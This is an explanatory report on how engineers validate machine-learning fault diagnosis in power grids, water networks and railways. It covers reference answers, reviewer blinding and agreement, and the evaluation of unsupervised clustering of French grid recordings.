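# Expert validation of AI fault diagnosis in power systems and other critical infrastructure

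## What AI fault diagnosis does and where people check it

Fault diagnosis means detecting a fault in equipment or a network and identifying its type, location and cause. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a short circuit on a power line, a leak in a water main or a failing sensor in a nuclear plant. Operators have long relied on protective devices, measuring instruments and experienced staff to diagnose faults. Machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from recorded data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, now do part of this work.

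Expert validation means that people who know the equipment check such a model. Reviewers judge the model's output away from live operation, with records at hand and no active alarm. Operators run the live system and must act on a diagnosis or reject it. How much either group can check depends on which part of the diagnosis the model performs and how soon somebody has to act on the result.

Automated diagnosis began with expert systems, which were popular in power engineering in the 1980s and 1990s. They applied if-then rules that engineers had supplied from their own practice, and an engineer could check a system by reading its rules. According to Martinez-Velasco, Serrano-Fontova and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Methods for Detection, Classification and Location of Faults*, machine learning became the predominant approach only after 2010. Most learned models rely on numerical weights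 fitted to data instead of readable rules, so experts have to judge them largely by their outputs.

### One short circuit, from waveform to repair

Suppose a storm knocks a tree onto a transmission line, connecting one of the line's three conductors to the ground. Current that should flow to customers now flows through the tree into the earth. At the stations on either end of the line, the measured current on that conductor rises sharply, its voltage drops, and the normally regular AC waveform becomes distorted.

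A protective relay at each station monitors those currents and voltages. When it detects a fault, it signals a circuit breaker, a heavy switch that disconnects the line, as NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) describes. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the continent's grid.) A common type of relay responds in about one cycle of the supply, or 17 milliseconds at 60 hertz, and the fastest need only a few milliseconds. The breaker takes a few cycles more. Both must act quickly because fault current can wreck equipment and a fault that lasts too long can destabilise the rest of the grid.

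Meanwhile, a fault recorder saves the waveforms from shortly before the disturbance until after the breaker opens. Engineers rely on these recordings to reconstruct the event, and a machine-learning model can take the same waveforms as input.

When breakers open, a control room operator has to decide whether to put the line back into service. Many faults are temporary. Lightning, for instance, can cause a short circuit on an overhead line without doing permanent damage. But if a tree is still resting on the conductor, re-energising the line would feed the fault again. The operator needs to know what kind of fault it is and where to send a crew, and is under pressure to act quickly. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that work under NERC, describes in its *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) a tendency to re-energise equipment after a protection event without thorough diagnostics.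 The urgency to restore power can then lead to the same protection failure again.

After the crew finds the tree, clears it and repairs the line, maintenance and protection engineers investigate why the tree stood so close to the conductor and whether every relay acted as it should. A template procedure from Texas RE, the regional body for Texas, makes an electrical engineer responsible for analysing each breaker operation and calls for the first part of the form to be completed within five business days. The binding deadline, set by NERC's standard *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, is much longer. A breaker's owner has 120 days to establish whether its protection equipment misoperated, and a further 60 days from finding a cause to draw up a corrective plan or explain why none would help.

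### Four tasks of unequal difficulty

Diagnosing the fault in the tree example involves four tasks. Detection is establishing that a fault exists. Classification is identifying its type, here one conductor shorted to ground. Location is finding where it is on the line, and root-cause finding is explaining why it happened. Machine learning research concentrates on the first three, and Martinez-Velasco and colleagues define fault diagnosis as only those three. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) sorts 119 studies under the same three headings, ranked from least to most complex.

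A high score on one task is poor evidence of performance on another. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a neural network that received 20 milliseconds of measurements from each of 9,022 simulated episodes on a 90-kilovolt double line. Its classification was almost perfect. It scored 0.991 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned cases. But its location estimates were off by an average of 10.2% of the line's length, which on a 50-kilometre line would send a crew about five kilometres from the fault.

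Such figures depend on the experiment's set-up. When Oelhaf and colleagues gave the network fewer measurements in the same experiment, its location error roughly doubled while its classification hardly changed. A conventional locator with synchronised measurements from both ends of the line outperformed the learned ones, though it had more information. The researchers also positioned the 20-millisecond windows using the simulator's record of when each fault began. A model in service has no such record and must find the moment itself, and the scores don't measure how well it would do so.

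Engineers can't always find the root cause either. A committee of protection engineers at ReliabilityFirst reviews its region's reports of protection failures every quarter, yet 17% of the failures from 2020 to 2024 are listed with the cause "unknown" or "other". ReliabilityFirst considers the unknown ones likely to recur because nobody found the underlying problem. These are failures of protection equipment, not faults in general, but they suggest a difficulty in testing a model on root causes. Scoring a diagnosis requires a reference answer, the best available account of what happened, and a fair share of events have none.

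### Learning with and without labels

In supervised learning, engineers label past recordings, for example as "conductor A to ground" or "no fault", and the training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The model can then assign the same labels to new recordings. If a type of fault was missing from the training set, the model has no label for it and will usually assign one of the existing labels instead.

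Unsupervised learning algorithms sort unlabeled recordings into groups by similarity. A group might contain short circuits caused by trees, or it might contain everything from a particular make of recorder. The algorithm cannot tell which kind of group it has found, because it uses only similarity. Such a group, or any other regularity a model has learned from recordings, is called a fault pattern. Someone who knows the equipment has to check whether the pattern corresponds to a real kind of fault.

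Most of the studies that Oelhaf and colleagues reviewed in 2025 used supervised learning, and they used unsupervised methods mainly where labels were unavailable. Labels are often unavailable at utilities that have years of recordings but few engineers free to label them.

### Misses and false alarms

For detection, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Model reports a fault | Model reports no fault |
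|---|---|---|
| **Fault present** | Hit | Miss |
| **No fault present** | False alarm | Correct silence |

The miss rate is the share of real faults that the model fails to report, calculated as misses divided by the sum of hits and misses. The false alarm rate is the share of fault-free cases that the model reports as faults, calculated as false alarms divided by the sum of false alarms and correct silences. Because the two rates have different denominators, a model with a low false alarm rate can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 40 of 1,000 recordings contain a fault. A model that catches 36 of them has a miss rate of 10%. If it also reports a fault in 48 of the 960 fault-free recordings, its false alarm rate is 5%, but 48 of its 84 alarms, more than half, are false.

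Protection engineers call the two goals dependability and security. NERC defines dependability as the degree of certainty that a relay will operate correctly, so a dependable relay has few misses. It defines security as the degree of certainty that a relay will not operate incorrectly, so a secure relay has few false alarms. The goals conflict because a more sensitive setting detects fainter faults but also reacts to more harmless disturbances.

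On a real grid, each relay protects a particular zone. A fault on the neighbouring line therefore belongs in the table's bottom row, and a relay that trips for it has raised a false alarm. NERC gives the example of a switch left in the off position, which stops a blocking signal from being sent, so a healthy line trips for a fault elsewhere. The table also leaves out timing, but NERC's standard counts slow trips as a kind of misoperation, alongside failures to trip and unnecessary trips.

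Figures from service need careful reading for the same reason. In the last quarter of 2025, the western grid of North America had 53 misoperations against 1,223 protection operations, a rate of 4.3%, according to the *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) from WECC, the regional body for that grid. Six of the 53 were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault. WECC rates these as more severe than unnecessary trips because the fault stays on the system longer than the design allows and more distant protection has to clear it. The 4.3% mixes both kinds of error, so it is neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate, and its denominator leaves out every time a relay rightly did nothing. A utility comparing a learned model with its existing relays has to count those occasions as well.

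### Where an expert can enter, and how much time there is

People who know the equipment can take part in this process at four points: labelling the data, reviewing the patterns a model has learned, accepting the model before use, and confirming a diagnosis while the event is still happening.

Labelling comes first, and its mistakes have the most far-reaching effects, because a supervised model learns wrong labels as readily as right ones. The archives that supply labels can contain errors. ReliabilityFirst notes that when its reviewers comment on a report, the company often chooses not to correct it, or forgets to update the entry after finding the root cause. A model trained on these uncorrected entries would learn the engineers' first guess at the cause.

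In pattern review, which follows training, an expert looks at the recordings a model has grouped together and decides whether they share a physical cause. This requires time and evidence beyond the waveforms, such as a crew's report of what it found.

Acceptance is the decision on whether a model may go into use. Conventional relays have an established process of standardised type tests against specified behaviour, followed by certification. Oelhaf and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that learned protection functions have no comparable basis for testing, auditing or certification. Published research does little to fill this gap, since only 16% of the 119 studies in their earlier review used real-world data. Accuracy figures from the other studies describe performance on simulators or laboratory set-ups, so a utility's engineers still have to find out whether those figures hold on their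 own lines.

Nobody can approve a relay's decision before it takes effect, because a relay acts in milliseconds and a person needs seconds to read an alarm. If a learned model sits inside the relay, people can check it only before installation or after the event, and the acceptance check before installation is the most important. A utility that wants a person to confirm each diagnosis has to use the model differently, such as to advise the control room after a conventional relay has isolated the fault.

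A control room operator has only minutes to check the model's diagnosis, which is enough to compare it with the breaker alarms and the readings from neighbouring stations but not to study waveforms at length. The main hazard at this stage is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alarm, instead of checking for oneself. A missing alarm matters because some faults are hard to detect. Martinez-Velasco and colleagues point out that a live conductor that falls on sand, gravel or asphalt may draw too little current to trip the usual protection. If the diagnostic tool also shows nothing, an operator who has come to rely on it may discount a telephone call about a wire on the road. Trials with deliberately wrong diagnoses can measure how often operators wrongly defer to the tool.

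Many tools show the operator an explanation next to the diagnosis, for example by highlighting the part of the waveform that most influenced it. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the model's output, and plausible if it looks right to an expert. For example, if a model reports a short circuit and the display highlights a voltage collapse on conductor A, the explanation is faithful if the model responded to that collapse. But the display would convince most protection engineers even if the model had responded to a quirk of that station's recorder. An expert's approval is therefore evidence only that the explanation is plausible, and establishing that it is faithful requires tests on the model itself.

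Maintenance and protection engineers have days to investigate, and under the NERC standard up to four months. They can collect the recordings from both ends of the line, read the indicators that show which part of a relay operated, test the relay on a bench and talk to the crew. Their conclusion comes too late to help the operator, but it can serve as the reference answer for judging the model's diagnosis and as a label for the next round of training. Some cases remain unresolved. If an owner still cannot rule out a misoperation, or cannot tell whether its own components were responsible, NERC requires it to notify any other companies that own part of the same protection, and they must then examine their own equipment.

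## Choosing the reviewers and the evidence they judge against

To check a model's diagnoses, a utility needs a reference answer for each test case and people who can judge the evidence for that answer. The best evidence comes from outside the signal that the model reads. In the storm example, the crew saw the tree lying on the conductor, so nobody had to interpret a waveform to know why the line had tripped. Few events leave such clear evidence. A lightning strike may leave no trace, leaks in a buried pipe are out of sight, and an old recording may come with only a log entry.

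### Five kinds of reference answer

The table lists the usual sources, from the strongest to the weakest as evidence about real equipment.

| Source | What it can establish | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection or teardown | The damage itself, its position and often its cause | Expensive; temporary faults leave nothing to find; crews seldom open equipment that raised no alarm |
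| Relay and breaker records | Which devices operated, and when | Relays sometimes misoperate, and faint faults may trip nothing |
| Operators' event logs | What staff concluded at the time, over years of events | Coarse times, blank entries, first guesses that nobody corrected |
| Simulator settings | The exact type, place and moment of a simulated fault | No evidence that real faults look the same |
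| An expert's reading of the signal the model saw | Whether a specialist would draw the same conclusion from that signal | No help with anything the signal does not contain |

An expert's reading comes last because the expert sees the same input as the model, and neither can detect a fault that the input doesn't show. The Acoustical Society of America's *Mitigating Train Derailments Through Proactive Condition Monitoring of Rolling Stock* gives an example from a test of railway bearings. One bearing's vibration passed the limit for healthy bearings after 730 hours, but its temperature never left the normal range. When the researchers took it apart, they found severe damage to the raceways, the surfaces on which the rollers run. An expert validating a temperature-based model from the temperature record alone would have called this bearing healthy. The model would probably have done the same,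 and the validation would have counted the missed fault as a correct answer.

Experts can also read a signal less accurately than the model. The Federal Railroad Administration published a blind test of a trackside acoustic detector on bearings with known defects. Researchers who evaluated the signals by hand could not distinguish every type of defect, but a computer model generally could. If their readings had been the reference answer, some of the model's correct diagnoses would have counted as errors. The test avoided this because the researchers knew the condition of the bearings from the start.

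Relay and breaker records are stronger because they come from separate devices, but they show what the protection did, which may differ from what happened on the line. If a relay trips for a fault on the neighbouring line, its record shows a trip even though its own line had no fault. Reviewers therefore need records from several devices, and preferably the crew's report as well.

### A grid event log and its gaps

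Most large collections of real grid events rely on logs. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2020) used one of the larger ones in *Learning-Based Real-Time Event Identification Using Rich Real PMU Data*. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) is a grid sensor that measures voltage and current in sync with distant PMUs, usually 30 or 60 times a second. The data came from more than 440 PMUs on the three main US grids in 2016 and 2017, and included an event log of 6,767 labels from the transmission companies' control systems. These labels are better than those in an ordinary log because the event types and times had been matched to the corresponding relay records, and system operators had verified them.

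Even so, 634 of the labels, or 9%, had no event type. All of these came from one grid, where they made up a third of the entries. The three grids' logs also used different event categories, so the researchers could not merge them. They developed and tested their model on the grid with the best data, which had 43 PMUs and 4,854 logged events.

Event times were another difficulty, because the log recorded them only to the nearest minute, and on one grid only to the day, while the model needed a two-second window around each event. Yuan and colleagues used an algorithm to search the PMU data near each logged time for the moment when the readings departed from normal. The event types therefore came from an independent source, but the exact times came from the same signal that the model would analyze. Such data can test classification but are a poor test of how precisely a model detects the start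 of a fault.

Even a large archive contains few labelled examples of rare events. *Power System Event Identification based on Deep Neural Network with Information Loading* (Shi, Foggo and Yu, 2020) used 1,147 cases from the eastern US grid, labelled by experts from utilities and regional grid operators. They included 825 line trips, 120 cases with no event and only 84 generator trips. To balance the classes, the researchers cut nine overlapping snapshots from each generator recording, which turned 84 events into 756 training and test examples. The extra snapshots can help a model learn, but they add no new expert labels, so if an expert mislabelled one generator trip, all nine of its snapshots have the wrong label.

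Researchers have since tried to train classifiers with few labels. Taghipourbazargani, Sankar and Kosut (2023), in *A Semi-Supervised Approach for Power System Event Identification*, compared three families of semi-supervised methods, which learn from labelled and unlabelled events together. Each method learns from the labelled events, assigns provisional labels to the others, and then trains a final classifier on both. Label spreading, which links similar events and passes labels along the links, performed best and improved identification considerably with a small number of labelled samples.

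That comparison used only simulated events, of just four kinds, and the researchers assumed that the exact time of each was known. They had hidden the true labels of the "unlabelled" events and could look them up afterwards, whereas a utility with an unlabelled archive has no true labels to check. The utility can use provisional labels for training, but scoring the model against them would compare one model's predictions with another's.

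### Simulated faults and real ones

Whoever runs a simulator chooses the fault and so knows the answer exactly, but simulated signals are cleaner than real ones. *Detectability of controlled leaks in an Andean water transmission main* contrasts simulated leak tests with field records, which also contain the effects of pump operation, changing demand and the limited resolution of instruments. For grids, Shi and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to generate PMU data in which the noise and the relations between distant sensors change as they do in reality. Data from working grids are also routinely missing. Yuan and colleagues found quality problems in their PMU data more than 30% of the time.

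A simulated test can also contain the wrong faults. In *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a leak-finding system on a model of a Chinese city's network. The system recommends action only if the evidence passes a set of checks, such as ruling out a faulty sensor or a surge in demand. On a standard set of simulated leaks, it recommended action on 20% of events and was right in 81.8% of those. The researchers then simulated the pressure signals from 194 leaks that the utility had repaired, placing each leak at its true location. The system recommended five excavations, three of them in the right district.

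Mu and colleagues attribute the poorer result mainly to the size of the leaks. The median repaired leak lost about 0.1 litres a second and all lost less than 4, whereas leaks on this network could be distinguished from sensor noise only at around 10 to 20 litres a second. Five recommendations are too few to give a reliable success rate, and because the pressure signals were simulated in both tests, neither shows how well the system would work with real sensor data. Still, the comparison shows that knowing the correct answer for every test case is of limited use if the test contains leaks that the utility rarely has.

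A protection engineer can check for the same problem on a power grid by comparing the simulated faults with the utility's fault history. The engineer can look at how many of the simulated faults involve a high-resistance contact, such as a conductor lying on dry ground, and whether the simulated network includes the solar and wind plants that now feed the real one. Published work often gives an outside reviewer little information for such checks. Of the 119 studies of machine learning in grid protection that Oelhaf and colleagues reviewed, 82.5% provided no access to their data, and 52.1% omitted basic details such as the sampling frequency.

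### When crews go and look

Water companies and railways can often send someone to check an alert. *Enhancing Sydney Water's Leak Prevention Through Acoustic Monitoring* (Nikoloska, Bykerk and colleagues, 2020) describes how Sydney Water did this after it began installing 204 acoustic sensors on pipes in five business districts in December 2019. The sensors recorded noise in the small hours, when traffic and water use are low, and the manufacturers' software flagged possible leaks. University analysts examined the flagged recordings, and the utility then sent technicians, who pinpointed leaks with listening equipment before digging and repairing.

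The sensors had led to 35 leak detections by the time of the report, and crews had verified and repaired 21 of them, or 60%. Crews had confirmed all 3 leaks in Penrith and 14 of 20 in central Sydney, but only 2 of 7 in Bankstown, where one sensor sat near two large stormwater structures and picked up noise whenever it rained. Nikoloska and colleagues do not say whether crews found nothing at the other 14 sites or had not yet finished with them, so 60% is a minimum. Delay could plausibly explain some of the 14, since one leak reported in mid-January waited until March for a crew.

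Once crews have checked every alert, the confirmation rate equals the detector's precision, which *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) defines as the fraction of detected anomalies that are genuine faults. Precision can differ greatly between detectors for the same equipment. MxV Rail, a railway research company, reported that about 97% of the bearings flagged by its acoustic detector had a defect serious enough to require replacement. *Defect detection in freight railcar tapered-roller bearings using vibration techniques* (Tarawneh, Montalvo and Wilson, 2021) cites manufacturer's data in which about 40% of the bearings removed from service between 2001 and 2007 had no discernible defect. The paper links these removals to railways' practice of pulling bearings that ran hotter than the others on the same train. Neither detector relied on machine learning, but crews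 can check a learned model's alerts in the same way.

High precision does not rule out missed defects, because crews visit only the places where an alarm sounded. According to Tarawneh and colleagues, the acoustic detector is good at finding bearings near the end of their life but misses early defects. Trackside heat detectors also missed 124 severely defective bearings in the United States and Canada from 2010 to 2018, and 117 of those caused derailments.

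The New York subway has published data on misses. The MTA (2025), which runs the subway, fitted trains with smartphones whose sound and vibration recordings feed a machine-learning model, and track inspectors walk to the places it highlights. The tool identified 92% of the defect locations that inspectors had found, which means it missed 8% if the inspectors found every defect. The 92% is not directly comparable with Sydney's 60% because it leaves out false alarms, so a tool that flagged every metre of track would score 100%. To measure both misses and false alarms, a company has to send people to some places where the tool reported nothing, or use routine inspections that already cover the whole network.

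Confirmed alerts become labels for training the next model, but repeated recordings of the same fault can also make that model's test results misleading. In a later Sydney study, *Vibro-Acoustic Distributed Sensing*, Bykerk and Valls Miro (2022) trained neural networks on recordings of leaks that technicians had confirmed on site. The better network reached accuracies between 94.6% and 98.5%. But about 55,000 audio files labelled as leaks came from only 87 detected leaks, many of which had made the same noise night after night. The researchers assigned files to training and testing at random, so recordings of the same leak could appear in both. The accuracy therefore reflects performance on leaks in the training data more than on new ones. Keeping all recordings of each leak in either the training set or the test set would have measured how well the network detects new leaks, which is what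 a utility wants to know.

### Who should judge, and under what conditions

A model that performs several diagnostic tasks needs several reviewers, each answering only the questions they are equipped to answer. A protection engineer can read waveforms and relay records, so is well suited to judge a fault's type and whether a relay should have tripped. An operator knows which lines were out for maintenance that day and whether a sudden change in voltage came from a fault or from planned switching. A maintenance technician knows what a cracked insulator or a corroded joint looks like, and is usually the best judge of the fault's cause.

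Reviewers should also be independent of the people who built or sold the model. Developers tend to interpret doubtful cases in its favour, and they know which kinds of case it handles well. The 97% for the acoustic bearing detector, for example, came from the company that developed it. The figure may be right, since a crack in a bearing is hard to dispute, but it would be more persuasive if an outside inspector had confirmed it. An engineer who labelled the training data is also a poor choice, even with no stake in the product, because the model learned from that engineer's judgements and agreement between the two is unsurprising.

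In practice suppliers are often closely involved. Uisce Éireann's *Effecting Transformational Change in Leakage Reduction within the Greater Dublin Area (GDA)* (2023) describes a trial of acoustic sensors by Ireland's water utility. An analyst compared alarms from neighbouring sensors and selected points of interest, where leakage engineers then pinpointed the leaks. The utility, the local authority and the sensor supplier met every week to discuss new points of interest and what crews had found at the previous ones. This is a sensible way to find leaks and learn to use the equipment, but in a formal validation the utility would want to reach its own conclusion on each case before the supplier offered an interpretation.

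Reviewers should also not see the model's answer until they have committed to their own. A reviewer who reads "conductor A to ground, 97% confidence" at the top of the file will look for signs of that fault and probably find some. This is automation bias, and it makes the model seem more accurate than it is. Someone outside the review can prepare the files by removing the model's output, including any highlighting on the waveform and any file name that reveals the answer. The files should be in random order and include cases where the model raised no alarm. After writing down an answer and seeing the model's, reviewers may change their minds, but their original answer stays on record.

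Field crews can't be fully blind, because they go out in response to an alert. The subway's inspectors even receive a clip of the suspicious sound. A company can reduce this bias by adding some unflagged locations to the crews' lists without saying which they are.

Finally, reviewers need to be able to answer "cannot tell". Without that option they have to guess, and nobody can distinguish their guesses from facts in the reference answers. Leaving 634 entries blank in the PMU log was more useful than inventing event types for them would have been. Mu and colleagues' replay of repaired leaks shows the harm of forced answers, though for a model rather than for reviewers. A system required to name a location every time would have ordered 194 excavations, with 12% of them in the right place.

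Reviewers could mark too many cases undecided to avoid difficult judgments, so it is worth asking them what further evidence would settle each case. Sometimes a colleague can supply it, for example a recording from the other end of the line. The validation report should state how many cases remained undecided and include the model's diagnoses for them. Dropping these cases without comment would probably make the model look better, since events that puzzle engineers are likely to be hard for the model too.

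### Agreement between reviewers

If two competent reviewers, working separately, often disagree, their answers are a shaky basis for scoring a model. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but this can be misleading. Two people who call most events faults will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

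Chance agreement is how often reviewers would agree if each kept the same proportion of each answer but distributed the answers at random. Kappa is 1 when reviewers agree on everything, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

Suppose two engineers each judge the same 100 events.

| | Engineer B: fault | Engineer B: no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
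| **Engineer A: fault** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Engineer A: no fault** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two engineers agree on 80 of the 100 events, 60 that both call faults and 20 that both call non-faults, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each calls 70 of the events faults. By chance, both would say "fault" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both would say "no fault" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The engineers achieved roughly half of the agreement possible beyond chance, so the 80% figure makes their agreement look much stronger than it is.

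Kappa also depends on how common faults are. If each engineer had called 90 of the 100 events faults and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be −0.11. They would not have agreed that any event was fault-free. A validation report should therefore give the full table as well as kappa. "Cannot tell" can form a third row and column, and the calculation stays the same.

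Kappa should be calculated from the answers reviewers gave before they talked to each other. They can then revisit the disputed cases, starting by looking for evidence that neither had, such as another station's recording, the relay's internal record or a crew's photographs. If that fails, a third engineer can judge the case without knowing who said what. A group discussion is quicker, but junior staff may defer to the most senior person. Some cases will still be disputed, and these should be grouped with the undecided ones instead of being put to a vote.

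Reviewers can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Any number of experts could have looked at the temperature record of the damaged bearing and agreed that it was healthy. Engineers who trained at the same company may also share a mistaken rule of thumb. In the worked example, one engineer must be wrong on each of the 20 disputed events, so the two make at least 20 errors in their 200 judgements, and their average accuracy cannot exceed 90%. The table sets no useful lower limit on their accuracy, because both could be wrong on any of the 80 events they agree on. The only way to find out is to check some of those agreed cases against stronger evidence, by opening the equipment or sending a crew to look.

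## Reviewing fault patterns that a model found without labels

A utility with thousands of unlabelled recordings cannot ask an engineer to read them all. At five minutes each, 12,000 recordings would take 1,000 hours. A clustering algorithm can sort the archive into groups of similar recordings. An expert then reads a few from each group and uses them to label the whole group, so one wrong judgement can mislabel hundreds of recordings.

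In 2025 a research group at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg tried this on recordings from RTE, the French transmission grid operator. It published figures for individual clusters, so readers can work out how much the expert's review established.

### From 12,053 recordings to 15 clusters

*Electrical Signals Databases* (Presvôts and Prevost, 2024) describes the archive RTE released, which has 12,053 recordings from 90-kilovolt lines. Each recording contains three voltages and three currents measured 6,400 times a second for about 3.3 seconds. The recordings come without event types, locations or event times.

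The Erlangen researchers first applied a Fourier transform, which measures how much of a signal lies at each frequency. A healthy voltage on a European grid lies almost entirely at 50 hertz, while a short circuit or a switching operation briefly adds other frequencies. They then condensed these frequency features with either principal component analysis (PCA) or t-SNE. PCA finds the combinations of features that vary most across the archive and drops the rest. t-SNE places the recordings on a map, usually in two dimensions, and keeps close neighbours together but largely does not preserve the distances between recordings that are far apart.

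Finally, the K-means algorithm sorted the recordings into 15 clusters. It starts with 15 centres, assigns each recording to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of the recordings assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

The two versions produced very different clusters. With PCA, the largest cluster held 7,364 recordings, or 61% of the archive, and the smallest held 29. With t-SNE, the clusters ranged from 471 to 1,169 recordings. A tidy t-SNE map is weak evidence of real groups, even when the clusters are similar in size. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that data with barely separated groups can produce exactly the same map as data with strongly separated ones. This happens because adding a constant to every squared distance between points makes the groups much less distinct but leaves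 the map unchanged.

Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point far from all the others. In their experiments, it often placed distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. In a fault archive, such an outlier might be the only recording of a rare equipment failure.

### What the expert looked at

Before the clustering, a power system expert labelled 100 randomly chosen recordings to get a first impression of the data. After it, the researchers randomly drew seven more from each of the 15 clusters and excluded one unusable recording, which brought the total to 204, or 1.7% of the archive. The expert could scroll through each recording and zoom in on details. For each one, the expert noted a broad class such as short circuit or switching, a specific type, the affected conductors and any comments.

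The published counts imply that the seven recordings came from the t-SNE clusters, each of which has at least nine reviewed recordings. Nine of the PCA clusters have two to four reviewed recordings, and one has none.

The expert labelled the recordings from the same waveforms that the algorithm had used, so the labels are the weakest kind of reference answer. Even so, they corrected the assumption that all 12,053 recordings in the archive were observed faults, as Presvôts and Prevost describe them. The expert labelled some as normal operation or switching.

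Later work suggests that many recordings in the same archive contain no fault. *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues, 2026) applied a rule-based detector to the archive, and the detector found the start of a fault in only 49.4% of the recordings. It caught 96.6% of the faults in a hand-checked subset of 300 recordings, so missed faults probably account for little of the other half. An engineer who assumed that every cluster was a type of fault would have labelled a good deal of routine switching as faults.

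### Purity and entropy

Purity measures how far each cluster consists of a single type of event:

purity = (recordings that belong to the commonest type in their own cluster) / (all reviewed recordings)

With t-SNE this was 147 of 204 recordings, a purity of 0.721. With PCA it was 124 of 204, or 0.608.

Entropy measures how mixed a cluster is and takes every type into account:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

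Here p is the share of each type in the cluster, and the sum runs over all types present. Entropy is 0 for a cluster with one type, 1 for an even split between two types, and 2 for an even split between four. If half of a cluster is short circuits, its purity is the same whether the other half is all switching or a mixture of five other types, but its entropy is higher for the mixture.

The researchers averaged these scores in two ways, and the choice reverses the result.

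| Measure | Better if | PCA | t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity, weighted by reviewed recordings | higher | 0.608 | 0.721 |
| Purity, each cluster counted equally | higher | 0.730 | 0.708 |
| Entropy, weighted by reviewed recordings | lower | 1.336 | 1.073 |
| Entropy, each cluster counted equally | lower | 0.767 | 1.095 |

PCA does better when each cluster counts equally because many of its clusters have only a few reviewed recordings. Four of them have a perfect purity of 1, each based on two or three recordings. The weighted figures are more informative because two chance matches in a small cluster can't offset a large mixed cluster.

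A purity score also needs a baseline, which is the purity of putting every recording into a single cluster. This equals the share of the most common event type. A purity of 0.608 would be little better than no clustering if 55% of the reviewed recordings were short circuits, but a considerable improvement if the most common type made up only 30%. The researchers reported purity without this baseline. Their PCA result shows only that the most common type's share was at most 61%, because splitting a single cluster can never lower purity.

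Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* notes that high purity is easier to reach with more clusters, and that purity is 1 if every item has its own cluster. An engineer should therefore not use purity to choose between 15 clusters and 40. The same source describes an alternative, normalised mutual information, which measures how much an item's cluster reveals about its type and corrects for the number of clusters. In its example of 17 items in three clusters, purity is 0.71 but normalised mutual information is only 0.36.

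### Why a compact cluster can be a mixed one

The silhouette score uses no labels, only distances. For one recording, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its cluster, and *b* its average distance to the recordings in the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 5, the silhouette is 0.6. Scores near 1 indicate compact, well-separated clusters, and scores near 0 indicate clusters that touch. A negative score means the recording is closer to another cluster than to its own.

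PCA's clusters were better separated than t-SNE's but less pure. Averaged over the reviewed recordings, the silhouette was 0.487 for PCA and 0.315 for t-SNE. PCA's largest cluster, which has 80 reviewed recordings, accounts for almost all of this difference between the methods. Its silhouette is high, at 0.729, but its purity is only 0.425, because only 34 of the 80 recordings were of the cluster's most common type. Without this cluster, PCA's purity would be 0.726 and its silhouette 0.331, both close to the figures for t-SNE.

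This is probably because PCA preserves the largest differences in the archive. If a few violent disturbances cause most of the variation, all milder events end up close together, even though an engineer needs to tell faint faults, switching operations and normal running apart. The purity of 0.608 probably understates the problem, because PCA's largest cluster holds 61% of the archive but supplied only 39% of the reviewed recordings. Weighting the clusters by their size in the archive would reduce PCA's purity to about 0.54, if the study numbers the clusters the same way in both tables.

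The silhouette figures are doubtful. The values of 0.487 and 0.315 are averages of the scores published for each cluster, but the study's summary table gives −0.744 for PCA and −0.399 for t-SNE, and its text gives 0.113 and 0.115. In the summary table, t-SNE scores higher than PCA. Even a reliable silhouette score would be a poor reason to accept a fault pattern, since a compact cluster of recordings from one faulty sensor would score just as high.

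### What seven matching recordings prove

Suppose an expert reads seven random recordings from a cluster and finds that all seven are short circuits between one conductor and the ground. This doesn't establish that the whole cluster should be given that name, because it may also contain other faults. If *p* is the true share of these short circuits in the cluster, the chance that all seven recordings match is *p*⁷. That is 48% if the share is 0.9, 21% if it is 0.8, and about 5% if it is 0.65.

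The 95% lower bound is the share at which seven matches would have a chance of exactly 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.65

This is a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains the two-sided version as the set of all values that a binomial test would not reject. Seven matches out of seven therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that at least 65% of the cluster is of that type. In the largest t-SNE cluster, which has 1,169 recordings, up to about 400 could be of another type. If one of the seven recordings does not match, the bound falls to 48%.

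The best t-SNE cluster in the study had 12 matches out of 12, which raises the bound to 78%. That bound is slightly too high, because the cluster was the best of 15 and the best result in a group is usually partly due to luck. The calculation also treats the expert's labels as correct.

### Clusters that are not kinds of fault

All the purity scores depend on the expert's labels, and the researchers did not report how well experts agreed, by Cohen's kappa or any other measure. A low purity could therefore mean that the algorithm grouped different events together, or that the expert labelled similar events inconsistently. One expert may call an event a switching operation, for example, while another calls it an unexplained transient.

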